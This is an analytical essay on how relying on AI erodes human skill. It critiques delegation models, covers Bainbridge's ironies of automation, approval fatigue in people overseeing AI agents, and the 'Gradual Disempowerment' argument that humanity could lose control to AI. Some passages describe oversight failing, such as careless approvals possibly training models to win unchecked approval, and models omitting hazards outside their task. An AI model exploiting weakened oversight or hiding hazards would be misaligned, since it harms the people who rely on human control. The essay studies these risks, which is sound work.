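The first equation is learning minus forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, so learning is multiplied by 1 − D. They learn slowly when they are close to mastery (the factor 1 − H) and when they know very little (the factor H + ε). The constant ε, set at 0.01, keeps learning from stopping at zero skill. People forget faster the more they delegate and the more skill they have to lose.

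In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The last term is social pressure, which makes people delegate because others do. Delegation reduces skill (o), and skill reduces delegation (o), so the two equations form a reinforcing loop.

This loop has two stable outcomes. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing. They outperform any AI with K below 1, so if they start delegating a little, they soon stop. In the other, people have no skill and delegate everything, so they get no practice, and the AI does better than they would. A tipping point lies between these outcomes, where the tendencies toward each balance. The table shows where it falls, calculated from the equations with the rates Park and colleagues use in their simulations (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5).

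| AI capability K | Skill at the tipping point | Share of tasks delegated there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.6% |

As K approaches 1, the tipping point moves closer to the full-skill outcome, so a smaller loss of skill can start the decline into dependence. At K = 1 the two meet, and dependence is the only stable outcome.

### The fall near K = 0.85

Park and colleagues report that skill collapses well before K reaches 1. They simulated 100 people by adding some randomness to the equations. Average skill stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.8, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.9. They attribute the early fall to random fluctuations that push people past the tipping point.

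The starting point may matter more than the randomness. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks. From there, the printed equations lead to dependence once K exceeds about 0.75, even without randomness. If people begin with a skill of 0.95, the threshold is about 0.84. (The simulation's threshold is higher than 0.75, probably because it assumes that AI can do only 70 per cent of tasks, a limit that the printed equations leave out.) So a threshold of 0.85 applies to people who start with a particular level of skill, and more skilled people could withstand better AI.

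Park and colleagues estimated K by dividing AI systems' scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. The model could still be right, because skill takes time to fade and test scores can overstate how useful AI is at work. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

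### What 20 per cent practice preserves

In the model, at K = 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, an increase of 92 per cent. But they started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60 per cent of their skill. Even when they did 40 per cent of tasks themselves, they ended at 0.53.

Unreliable AI had a similar effect. Skill ended at 0.13 when the AI never failed and at 0.35 when it failed a quarter of the time, because every failure made people practise.

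The benefit of practice also depends on how the model treats people with little skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, assume that forgetting slows down faster than learning as skill shrinks. If people always delegate a share p of their tasks, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the speed of forgetting relative to learning. Any regular practice, however little, therefore preserves some skill. In the equations of Park and colleagues, learning and forgetting slow down together, so if forgetting outweighs learning, almost no skill remains. The next table gives the long-run skill under both sets of equations, with forgetting at 0.6 times the speed of learning and people delegating as much as they are allowed to.

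| Share of tasks done without AI | Park and colleagues | Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 29% |
| 50% | 41% | 63% |
| 80% | 85% | 87% |

The models give nearly the same results when people practise a lot, but very different results at 20 per cent practice, the level that Park and colleagues recommend. (Their simulation gives a better result there than their printed equations, again probably because it limits what AI can do.) Using either model to find the safe amount of practice for a skill therefore requires measuring how fast people forget and relearn it.

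### How well the data support the model

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates for four fields, each from one reported decline. The 17 per cent gap among the Turkish pupils after four sessions, for example, gives β = 0.047 per session. A rate can be chosen to fit any single decline, so these estimates can't show whether the equations are right, as Park and colleagues partly acknowledge. The model also treats what the pupils never learned as forgotten.

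A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the first equation accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Simpler curves fitted slightly better but needed 16 or 30 parameters, and the equation did better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. That comparison is probably too generous to the equation, because an equation for change also needs a starting score for each country, and the three parameters don't include those 15 numbers. Much of the variation also comes from lasting differences between high-scoring and low-scoring countries.

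The bigger problem is that the fit uses each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. People can be online without delegating their maths homework, and hardly any internet use involved AI chatbots before the end of 2022. Internet adoption also rose alongside many other changes in schools and families. Because Park and colleagues took D from data, the fit doesn't test the second equation, which produces the tipping point.

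### How long recovery would take

The claim of near-irreversibility comes from the factor H + ε. When H is zero and people stop delegating, skill grows at a rate of only α × ε. The PISA fit gives α = 0.013, so with ε = 0.01 the implied recovery time is 1/(0.013 × 0.01), or about 7,700 units of time. Park and colleagues don't state the unit, but it is almost certainly a year, because the fitted rates with 90 per cent of tasks delegated lower a score of 500 by about 1.6 points per unit, and the average PISA score across OECD countries fell by about 1.5 points a year.

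In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 350 years. The recovery time of 7,700 years is mistaken because it assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start. The paper's supplement makes the same mistake with the simulation's faster learning rate, giving 2,000 time units to reach half skill when the equation gives about 92.

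Even 350 years is too long for a person to relearn a skill. The equation treats someone who has lost a skill like someone who never had it, so it implies that a child who knows no maths would also need 350 years to learn it. Children learn much faster because adults teach them.

The fitted rates don't support the claim about a decade of delegation either. Ten years of complete delegation would lower a score of 500 to about 480, and about eight years of practice would restore it. Skill would take around a thousand years to fall to 1 per cent of its full level. Other skills may fade much faster, but the highest weekly rate of loss that Park and colleagues estimate comes from the disputed Polish colonoscopy study.

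Research on memory also suggests that people relearn faster than they first learned. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that relearning lists of meaningless syllables after a month took him about a fifth less time than memorising them had. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested people on Spanish they had studied at school up to 50 years before. They had lost much of it in the first few years, but a good part of the rest lasted for decades.

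The type of skill matters too. In a 1998 review of studies of unused skills, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. This is discouraging because people now hand cognitive tasks to AI. But how much of a skill people lose is a separate question from how quickly they can relearn it.

Park and colleagues cite Ebbinghaus and Bahrick, and allow for the traces that earlier learning leaves by setting a floor of 0.25 on an individual's skill. They calculate that recovery from a skill of 0.01 takes 78 units, and the higher floor shortens this to 28. They reserve the floor of 0.01 for institutions that have lost a capability altogether, which is the case where slow recovery is plausible. If the accountants had lost their old files and knowledgeable colleagues as well as the software, they would have had to work the methods out from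 the tax law.

### A trap without slow learning

Dependence can persist even when relearning is easy. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who work either with AI or without it. Without AI, a person's skill s grows at the rate λ(1 − s), so beginners learn fastest and need no existing skill to improve. With AI, skill shrinks towards zero. A person produces s without AI and a fixed amount b with it. People occasionally compare results with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

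Suppose b is 0.6, so that someone using AI produces 60 per cent as much as an expert working alone. A population of experts keeps working without AI, because anyone who tries it does worse. But a population that has already lost its skill keeps using AI, even though everyone would eventually produce more without it. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and is likely to go back before catching up. Independent work spreads only if each person who gives up AI wins over more than one other before returning to it, and with Lambiotte's standard rates this happens only if b is below 0.32.

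If people reconsider once a week, someone with no skill could match the AI in less than five weeks at those rates. People stay trapped because they compare today's results instead of considering what they could do in five weeks. Someone who planned ahead, or whose employer accepted a month of poor work, could get out. Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the five-week figure is only an illustration.

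People return to their own work more easily when they can relearn skills faster. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, people returned at any b below 0.49. The speed of forgetting didn't affect this limit, but faster forgetting made it easier for a population to become dependent. With b at 0.6, the share of AI users at the tipping point fell from 71 to 48 per cent when skills faded four times as fast. A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, could also leave people dependent after it ended, and it didn't need to last as long if skills faded quickly.

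There aren't always two stable outcomes. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that the trap disappears if people retain enough practice while they work with AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it disappears if the share of delegated work is fixed, because falling skill then can't lead to more delegation. When people can adjust that share, better AI makes more starting points end in low skill. Learning from the AI's output raises people's final skill but doesn't remove the low-skill outcome.

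### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

A society can also lose knowledge without any individual noticing the loss. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. If AI supplies the advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to study the case. General knowledge then goes out of date faster than people renew it, which makes studying any one case even less useful.

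Whether general knowledge collapses depends on how sharply people cut their effort to learn when the reward for it falls. Let X be the stock of general knowledge and η the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. When X is small, the reward for studying is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X^(η/2), while the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X². If η is above 4, effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a small stock disappears. If η is below 4, even a tiny stock grows back, although better AI still leaves society with less general knowledge than before.

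An elasticity of 4 is high. It means a 10 per cent cut in the reward would reduce studying by about a third. A response that large seems possible for volunteers, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI. It seems much less likely for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever AI can do. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that professional norms, curiosity and obligation can keep people learning.

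The model also replaces everyone at once each period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and argues that including the overlap would change the conclusions about stability.

### Unable or unwilling

In all these models, good AI gives people less reason to do the work themselves, so they learn less. The obstacle to recovery differs between models and usually depends on one assumption.

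| Model | Why people don't recover | What would help them recover |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | People with no skill learn almost nothing | Teachers, records or traces of the old skill |
| Lambiotte | People give up before their skill returns | Faster relearning, or planning further ahead |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People study much less when it pays less | Norms or rules that keep them studying |

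Sometimes an employer decides whether people practise. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm that involves workers in tasks AI does better, so that they can take over when it fails. More reliable AI makes this less necessary but also gives workers fewer chances to learn, so the firm may involve them most when the AI is moderately reliable. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that letting skill decline can be the right decision by a manager's own accounts, because the savings come now and the organisation bears the loss later.

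Low skill and low effort need different remedies. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, points out that as AI becomes more reliable, checking its work catches fewer errors and so brings less benefit. People may then check less, even though they are just as able to do it. More reward or responsibility for checking may be enough to reverse the decline. If the ability itself has faded, they may need practice or retraining.

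Heydari also recommends measuring relearning curves, which record how quickly lost performance returns and what it takes to restore it. Nobody has yet fitted any of these models to such a curve, so the models' estimates of recovery time remain guesses.

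## The skills people need to take control back from AI

Someone who has to take over a chemical plant within minutes has no time to relearn skills, even if relearning is fast. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation puts people in that position. Engineers automate the parts of a process they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice between failures, and a failing plant takes more skill to run than one that is working normally.

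To take control back from an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide to step in, and do the job without the system. They also have to train successors if the ability to take over is to outlast their own careers. Reliance on AI can weaken each of these abilities, though not always by eroding skill.

### Noticing that something is wrong

According to experiments that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators copy the readings into a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

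People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, when users stop looking closely at what they approve. Suppose a developer approves 100 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful (invented figures). She will encounter a harmful one about every ten working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

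Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could reinforce itself, though they have not measured this. AI companies commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could make later models better at producing work that people approve without checking carefully.

Most of this evidence concerns the limits of attention, which affect skilled people too. It doesn't show that people get worse at noticing faults the longer they use AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that someone can keep reviewing and approving an agent's work while paying only superficial attention, and that researchers know little about how the quality of oversight changes over repeated work. The disputed Polish colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring such a decline, since finding growths depends on noticing them.

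The AI may also leave out something a person needs to see. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that would otherwise report a hazard but omit it because it lies outside the task. If a hospital's AI checks a scan for fractures and doesn't mention a tumour, a doctor who trusts the AI is less likely to look for one.

### Working out what the fault is

Diagnosis draws on two kinds of knowledge, which people lose at very different speeds. One is an understanding of how the process works. Bainbridge argued that people develop this by trying things and seeing the results, and that they recall it less easily the less they use it. The other is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has only been watching may lack this knowledge even with years of experience,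 but can recover it in minutes if conditions in the plant leave enough time.

Programmers who use AI may lose both. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). One explained that tracking down a hard bug by hand used to mean reading a lot of unrelated code and documentation, which was how people learned the system. Now Claude takes them straight to the problem.

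The company calls the result a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something clever in a dangerous way, which only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. Another employee worried less about losing the ability to code unaided than about losing the ability to use AI safely.

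Supervision was already a large part of the job. More than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and one employee estimated that over 70 per cent of their own work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. From February to August 2025, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, went from taking about 10 actions before it needed human input to taking about 20. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites the company's report that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code.

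The staff study is good evidence of what engineers worry about, but weak evidence that they have lost skills, because nobody tested them without Claude. Their answers were also not anonymous, and people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. Some interviewees said they were learning faster. But the worry about losing skills fits the trial of programmers new to Trio, in which those with AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging questions.

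Experienced developers also take shortcuts when they supervise agents. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, these developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they are least useful when the plan or the tests are wrong.

AI is also a good diagnostic tool, which complicates the argument. Of the staff Anthropic surveyed, 55 per cent used Claude daily to find and fix bugs, making this the most common daily use. A team with AI is therefore probably better at diagnosing most faults than it was before. The exceptions are faults in the AI itself and faults that leave the team without it.

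### Deciding to step in

Someone who suspects a fault has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the system is malfunctioning, H the harm that stopping it would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping it if it is working properly. Stopping is worthwhile on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C/(C + H)

If H is $900,000 and C is $100,000, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to justify stopping. But C depends on how well people can do the work themselves in the meantime. If they are so out of practice that stopping costs $900,000, they should wait until they are 50 per cent sure. Losing the ability to do the work therefore makes even sensible people slower to intervene, even when they judge the system as well as ever.

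Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because being skilled lets operators know they can take over if they have to.

The review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes teams in which nobody is sure whether the person or the AI has the final say. Under pressure, people may also hand moral responsibility to a system that seems objective, or come to feel that objecting is pointless. The review combines findings from hospitals, newsrooms, the military and other settings, but its account of how these problems lead to one another still needs testing. It also reports the opposite problem, that people sometimes abandon an accurate system after seeing it make a single mistake.

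### Doing the work without the system

In the studies Bainbridge drew on, an experienced operator moved a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshot and corrected repeatedly. She expected an expert who had spent years only watching the plant to perform like the beginner. Poor control would also make diagnosis harder, because the operator would have trouble telling whether an odd reading came from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

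A later study of pilots found more mixed results. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If office work is similar, people will remember the routine of a task longer than the thinking behind it, which is also roughly what happened to the accountants who lost their software.

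How much this ability matters depends on whether people can safely stop the system. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so somebody or something must be able to control it. When a failure develops within seconds, no human can respond in time. She thought engineers should then either provide a reliable automatic response or, if the possible damage was unacceptable, not build the plant.

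Teams also need enough skilled people to do the work. A team that has tripled its output with AI can't sustain that output by hand, even if its members are as skilled as ever. It may not need all of that output. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Most teams could presumably drop such work during an outage, but they would still have to do the rest.

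### Training successors

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience. Similarly, a senior engineer at Anthropic said that learning to program the hard way had taught them what a good answer from Claude should look like, and thought that someone starting now would have to make a deliberate effort to learn as much. But AI may reduce mentoring without reducing learning. Another engineer, who regretted that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, said they also got better answers and learned faster.

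Juniors can't learn on the job unless somebody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

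SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Higher interest rates are one rival explanation, since they also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment overall but don't seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

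Demand for experienced programmers is recovering. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US listings for software jobs have risen by 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers has fallen by 20 per cent. Stan's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (2026) reports research at Harvard and INSEAD which found that start-ups built around AI hire 15 per cent fewer entry-level staff than other start-ups. However, Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) cites a survey in which most firms said they would continue to hire for entry-level jobs, although firms can do that and still hire fewer people than before.

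These figures count jobs, and nobody has yet shown that the drop in jobs for beginners has led to a shortage of skill. A profession can take on a fifth fewer beginners and still replace the experts it needs. Any shortage would come late, because a 24-year-old who doesn't get a job this year would not have become a senior engineer until the 2030s. Firms also have little reason to prevent a shortage. Each can save money by hiring people other firms have trained, until too few firms are training anyone.

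### The right to switch off

Organisations can lose these abilities while keeping full legal control. For example, a benefits office might replace 360 of its 400 caseworkers with an AI system. The minister could still legally switch the system off, but each remaining caseworker would then have ten times as many claims to decide, and most claimants would go unpaid for months. In the formula above, C would be so large that she would tolerate a system she strongly suspected of making mistakes.

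Laws on human oversight usually focus more on people's authority to intervene than on the skills they need to do it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to intervene and override the output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people were largely unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that such policies can create a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate.

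Rohde explains how a firm might reach this point without anyone intending it. AI produces work that looks good, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skills needed to do it. They hire less and rely more on outside suppliers. Output holds up, but the firm loses people who know why its systems are built as they are, and notices the loss only when something breaks. This account of how shifting the burden could occur in a firm is plausible, but Rohde assembled it from other research and did not observe it in any one company.

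*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that switching a system off does not bring back the abilities it displaced. The paper's two main cases don't show this directly. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down women, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the algorithm was gone, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The Dutch case shows how long harm can last, but it provides little evidence about lost skill. For that, Frimpong cites the earlier paper on the accounting firm, so much of the argument about organisations still rests on that one case.

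### Dependence in "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. They think people are safe partly because economies and governments depend on them. This dependence runs in the opposite direction from the earlier examples, such as the insurance branch that was in danger because it depended on head office.

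| Premise | The part that dependence plays |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will | None so far |
| 2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought | Institutions depend on people |
| 3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken | Institutions stop depending on people |
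| 4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively | Fewer workers are in a position to refuse |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so harm in one can spread | People may lose influence in several at once |
| 6. People could end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them | People depend on institutions that don't need them |

The argument depends most on the third premise. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and an employer has to offer terms that workers will accept. If AI does the work, those incentives weaken, and people's remaining influence comes from their votes and whatever they own. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to invest less in human skills as AI takes over, and warn that people may still formally supervise institutions without controlling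 them. Relying on one institution to make up for influence lost in another would shift the burden again.

When workers lose the skills to do a job, the change in the third premise becomes harder to reverse, because the institution no longer has an alternative to AI. Workers who still have those skills keep some bargaining power even while they are idle, because the institution could go back to them.

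But people can have influence without being needed for work. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them and politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working people run the institutions that pay pensions and expect to receive pensions themselves. The example therefore shows that some people can keep influence without working, but not that everyone could.

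Critics have also questioned how the later premises fit together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. AI progress depends on working supply chains, investors and governments. If AI damaged these badly enough, progress might stall before the loss of power became permanent, though the damage would also harm people.

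The sixth premise needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may still hold real decision rights, have other ways to get the work done, and run institutions able to change the arrangement. A society would be permanently disempowered only if it had lost its influence and every realistic way to regain it. The evidence on skills currently falls far short of showing this, especially since the claims that recovery would take centuries rest on poor calculations.

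### When other AI systems could do the recovering

People may not need the skills if another AI system can detect the fault and take over. Bainbridge accepted automatic takeover for failures that happen too fast for any human to handle. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people and AI working together often did worse than whichever was better alone, especially when that was the AI. Involving people in every decision can therefore make ordinary work worse, so the main reason to keep their skills is that the AI may fail.

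A backup system helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Suppose the main system fails once in ten years. If the backup also fails on one in 100 of those occasions, both will be down about once in 1,000 years. If it fails on half of them, because both systems run on the same model or in the same data centre, both will be down about once in 20 years. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become linked in this way if essential institutions share models and infrastructure.

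Even with a truly independent backup, someone has to judge which system to believe when the two disagree about whether something is wrong, or choose a rule in advance for settling such disagreements. That takes far fewer people than doing the work by hand, but they need to understand the work well.

### When a skill is obsolete

Some of Anthropic's engineers were unconcerned about losing skills. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering, but said the skills weren't needed now and could come back if they ever were. Another objected that the worry about getting rusty assumes programming will one day go back to how it was. Colleagues compared the change to earlier ones, such as the move to languages that manage a computer's memory automatically. After that move, most programmers lost their understanding of memory, and software development carried on.

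A new tool makes an old skill obsolete when people can trust the tool without having the skill. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, so few programmers ever need to read its output. An AI model may write something other than what the programmer wanted, and at present someone often has to read the code to find out. Typing out routine code by hand may well be obsolete already, but the ability to judge code will be needed until automatic checks can catch the faults that an experienced reader would.

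### When a few experts are enough

Almost nobody can run a power grid, but people depend on one every day without much danger, and most of them don't need to learn how to run it. Grids still need specialists, though. Bainbridge quoted engineers who pointed out that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and expand them.

This kind of dependence on specialists is safe as long as they get enough practice, have the authority to act, can train replacements, and are numerous enough to handle the worst emergency. Dependence on AI could meet those conditions too. A country might need only a few thousand people who can audit and rebuild its most important systems, and could afford to pay them even if they were rarely busy.

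A small group of experts would not resolve Kulveit and colleagues' concern, though. The experts could repair a failed system, but everyone else would still have lost their bargaining power, and the experts might not use theirs to help other people.

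## Income transfers and the pressure for structural reform

If AI took over most paid work, people would lose both wages and bargaining power. Governments could replace the wages by sending everyone money, but some critics fear that people who could pay their rent again might stop demanding a say in who owns AI systems and how firms use them. That would be a case of shifting the burden, with hardship as the problem symptom and the payment as the symptomatic solution. The fundamental solution would be structural reform, meaning a change in who owns, decides or bargains.

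### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI lowers people's income from work.
2. Income transfers relieve the hardship that follows.
3. As the hardship eases, people press less for changes in ownership, bargaining power or the control of technology.
4. Without that pressure, the changes don't come.

The first premise is still mostly a forecast. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) cites a count of 87,000 US job cuts attributed to AI between January and May 2026. US employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts make up about 1% of layoffs over those five months. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a shortfall in jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI, but no losses across the economy.

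In *Beyond Redistribution*, Ava Liu, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard Law School, gives a version of the argument that focuses on who makes decisions about technology. People choose what to automate. Shops, for example, brought in self-checkout to cut labour costs by moving work to customers. Liu argues that technology leaders who promote universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, present automation as inevitable, so that the only thing left to discuss is how to compensate the losers. She wants workers to influence what gets automated through unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries, and she wants different rules on data and intellectual property.

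She also suggests that payments could speed up automation, because firms and investors would know that the state will support the people they displace. This would be a fix that fails, since the payments would add to the job losses that made them necessary. The effect may be small. A firm deciding whether to automate mostly compares wages with the cost of the machine, and it considers what happens to dismissed workers only if they can cause trouble or the law makes it pay. Taxing automation to fund the payments would also discourage it.

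Liu accepts that a basic income would help displaced workers, but doubts that the proposed payments are large enough to free anyone from work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once proposed a fund that would have paid about $13,500 a year after ten years. Liu's criticism raises a problem for the third premise, because a payment too small to end hardship would also leave much of the pressure for reform in place. The transfer argument therefore applies best to generous payments.

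### Payments proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed something close to a plain income transfer. In an essay quoted in Knight (2026), *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, he wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. According to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, Amodei also wants tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. None of these measures would change who owns or controls the AI companies.

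Other proposals would give citizens a stake in the wealth that AI creates. Altman told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough and now favours such a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that goes further. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the bill would put half of the largest American AI companies into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5 per cent would come to about $1,000 per person a year.

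| Who proposed it | What people would receive | Change in who owns or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | A basic income, if job losses are large and permanent | None from the payment itself |
| Elon Musk | A government-funded "universal high income" | None specified |
| Sam Altman | A share of AI-driven wealth or of computing power | Citizens would own a stake |
| Bernie Sanders | About $1,000 a year at first | The public would own half of the largest firms, and a commission could block harmful decisions |
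| James Talarico | A share of AI companies' profits | Citizens would own a piece of the companies |

The description of Musk's plan comes from *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026). Talarico made his "AI dividend" central to his US Senate campaign in Texas (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

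The argument that payments prevent structural reform applies most directly to the plans in the first two rows. The other plans would include some of that reform, although owning shares doesn't always bring control. Someone who receives a dividend from a fund may have no more say over the companies it invests in than someone who receives a government cheque.

### Why delay might be fatal

In the 1995 simulation of shifting the burden, the loss of pressure for a lasting cure delayed that cure but did not prevent it when there was no other harm. If income transfers worked the same way, people would get relief now and reform later, which many would consider a good trade.

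The argument that delay is dangerous also depends on the premise that people's bargaining power shrinks as AI replaces their labour. A strike works because the employer loses money while people are not working, so it has no force against an employer that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to change in a similar way once they no longer depend on taxing wages. On this view, people who postpone their demands may later have no means of enforcing them.

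A small model shows how much difference this makes. Let p be the pressure people apply, as a share of what they would apply without payments. Their bargaining power starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate s per year. Each year's progress towards reform is pressure multiplied by power. Adding up all future years gives p/s, the most progress that people can ever make. Suppose that reform takes ten years of full pressure at today's level of power. (All of these figures are invented.)

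| Pressure | Power stays the same | Power halves every 30 years | Power halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| Three-quarters | 13 years | 16 years | 37 years |
| Half | 20 years | 27 years | Never |

If power stays the same, halving the pressure only doubles the wait for reform. If power halves every ten years, reform never comes unless people keep up at least 69 per cent of their original pressure. If power halves every five years, reform fails even at full pressure, so people gain nothing by refusing the payments. The transfer argument is strongest when power is shrinking, but slowly enough that people could still win reform by pressing hard.

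Nobody has measured either number for AI. The answer also depends on where people's power comes from, because losing a job takes away the ability to strike but not the right to vote.

### When a promise of money isn't enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, studied a similar choice between payments and power. They asked why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote, knowing that the poor would use it to tax them. They argued that the elites feared revolution and could not credibly promise to keep paying the poor.

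In their model, the poor are a majority but can threaten revolution only in some years. Any given year has probability q of being one of them. When the threat appears, the elite can hand out money and keep power, or extend the vote permanently. When the threat disappears, an elite that has kept power stops paying. The poor know this, so they discount any promise of future money.

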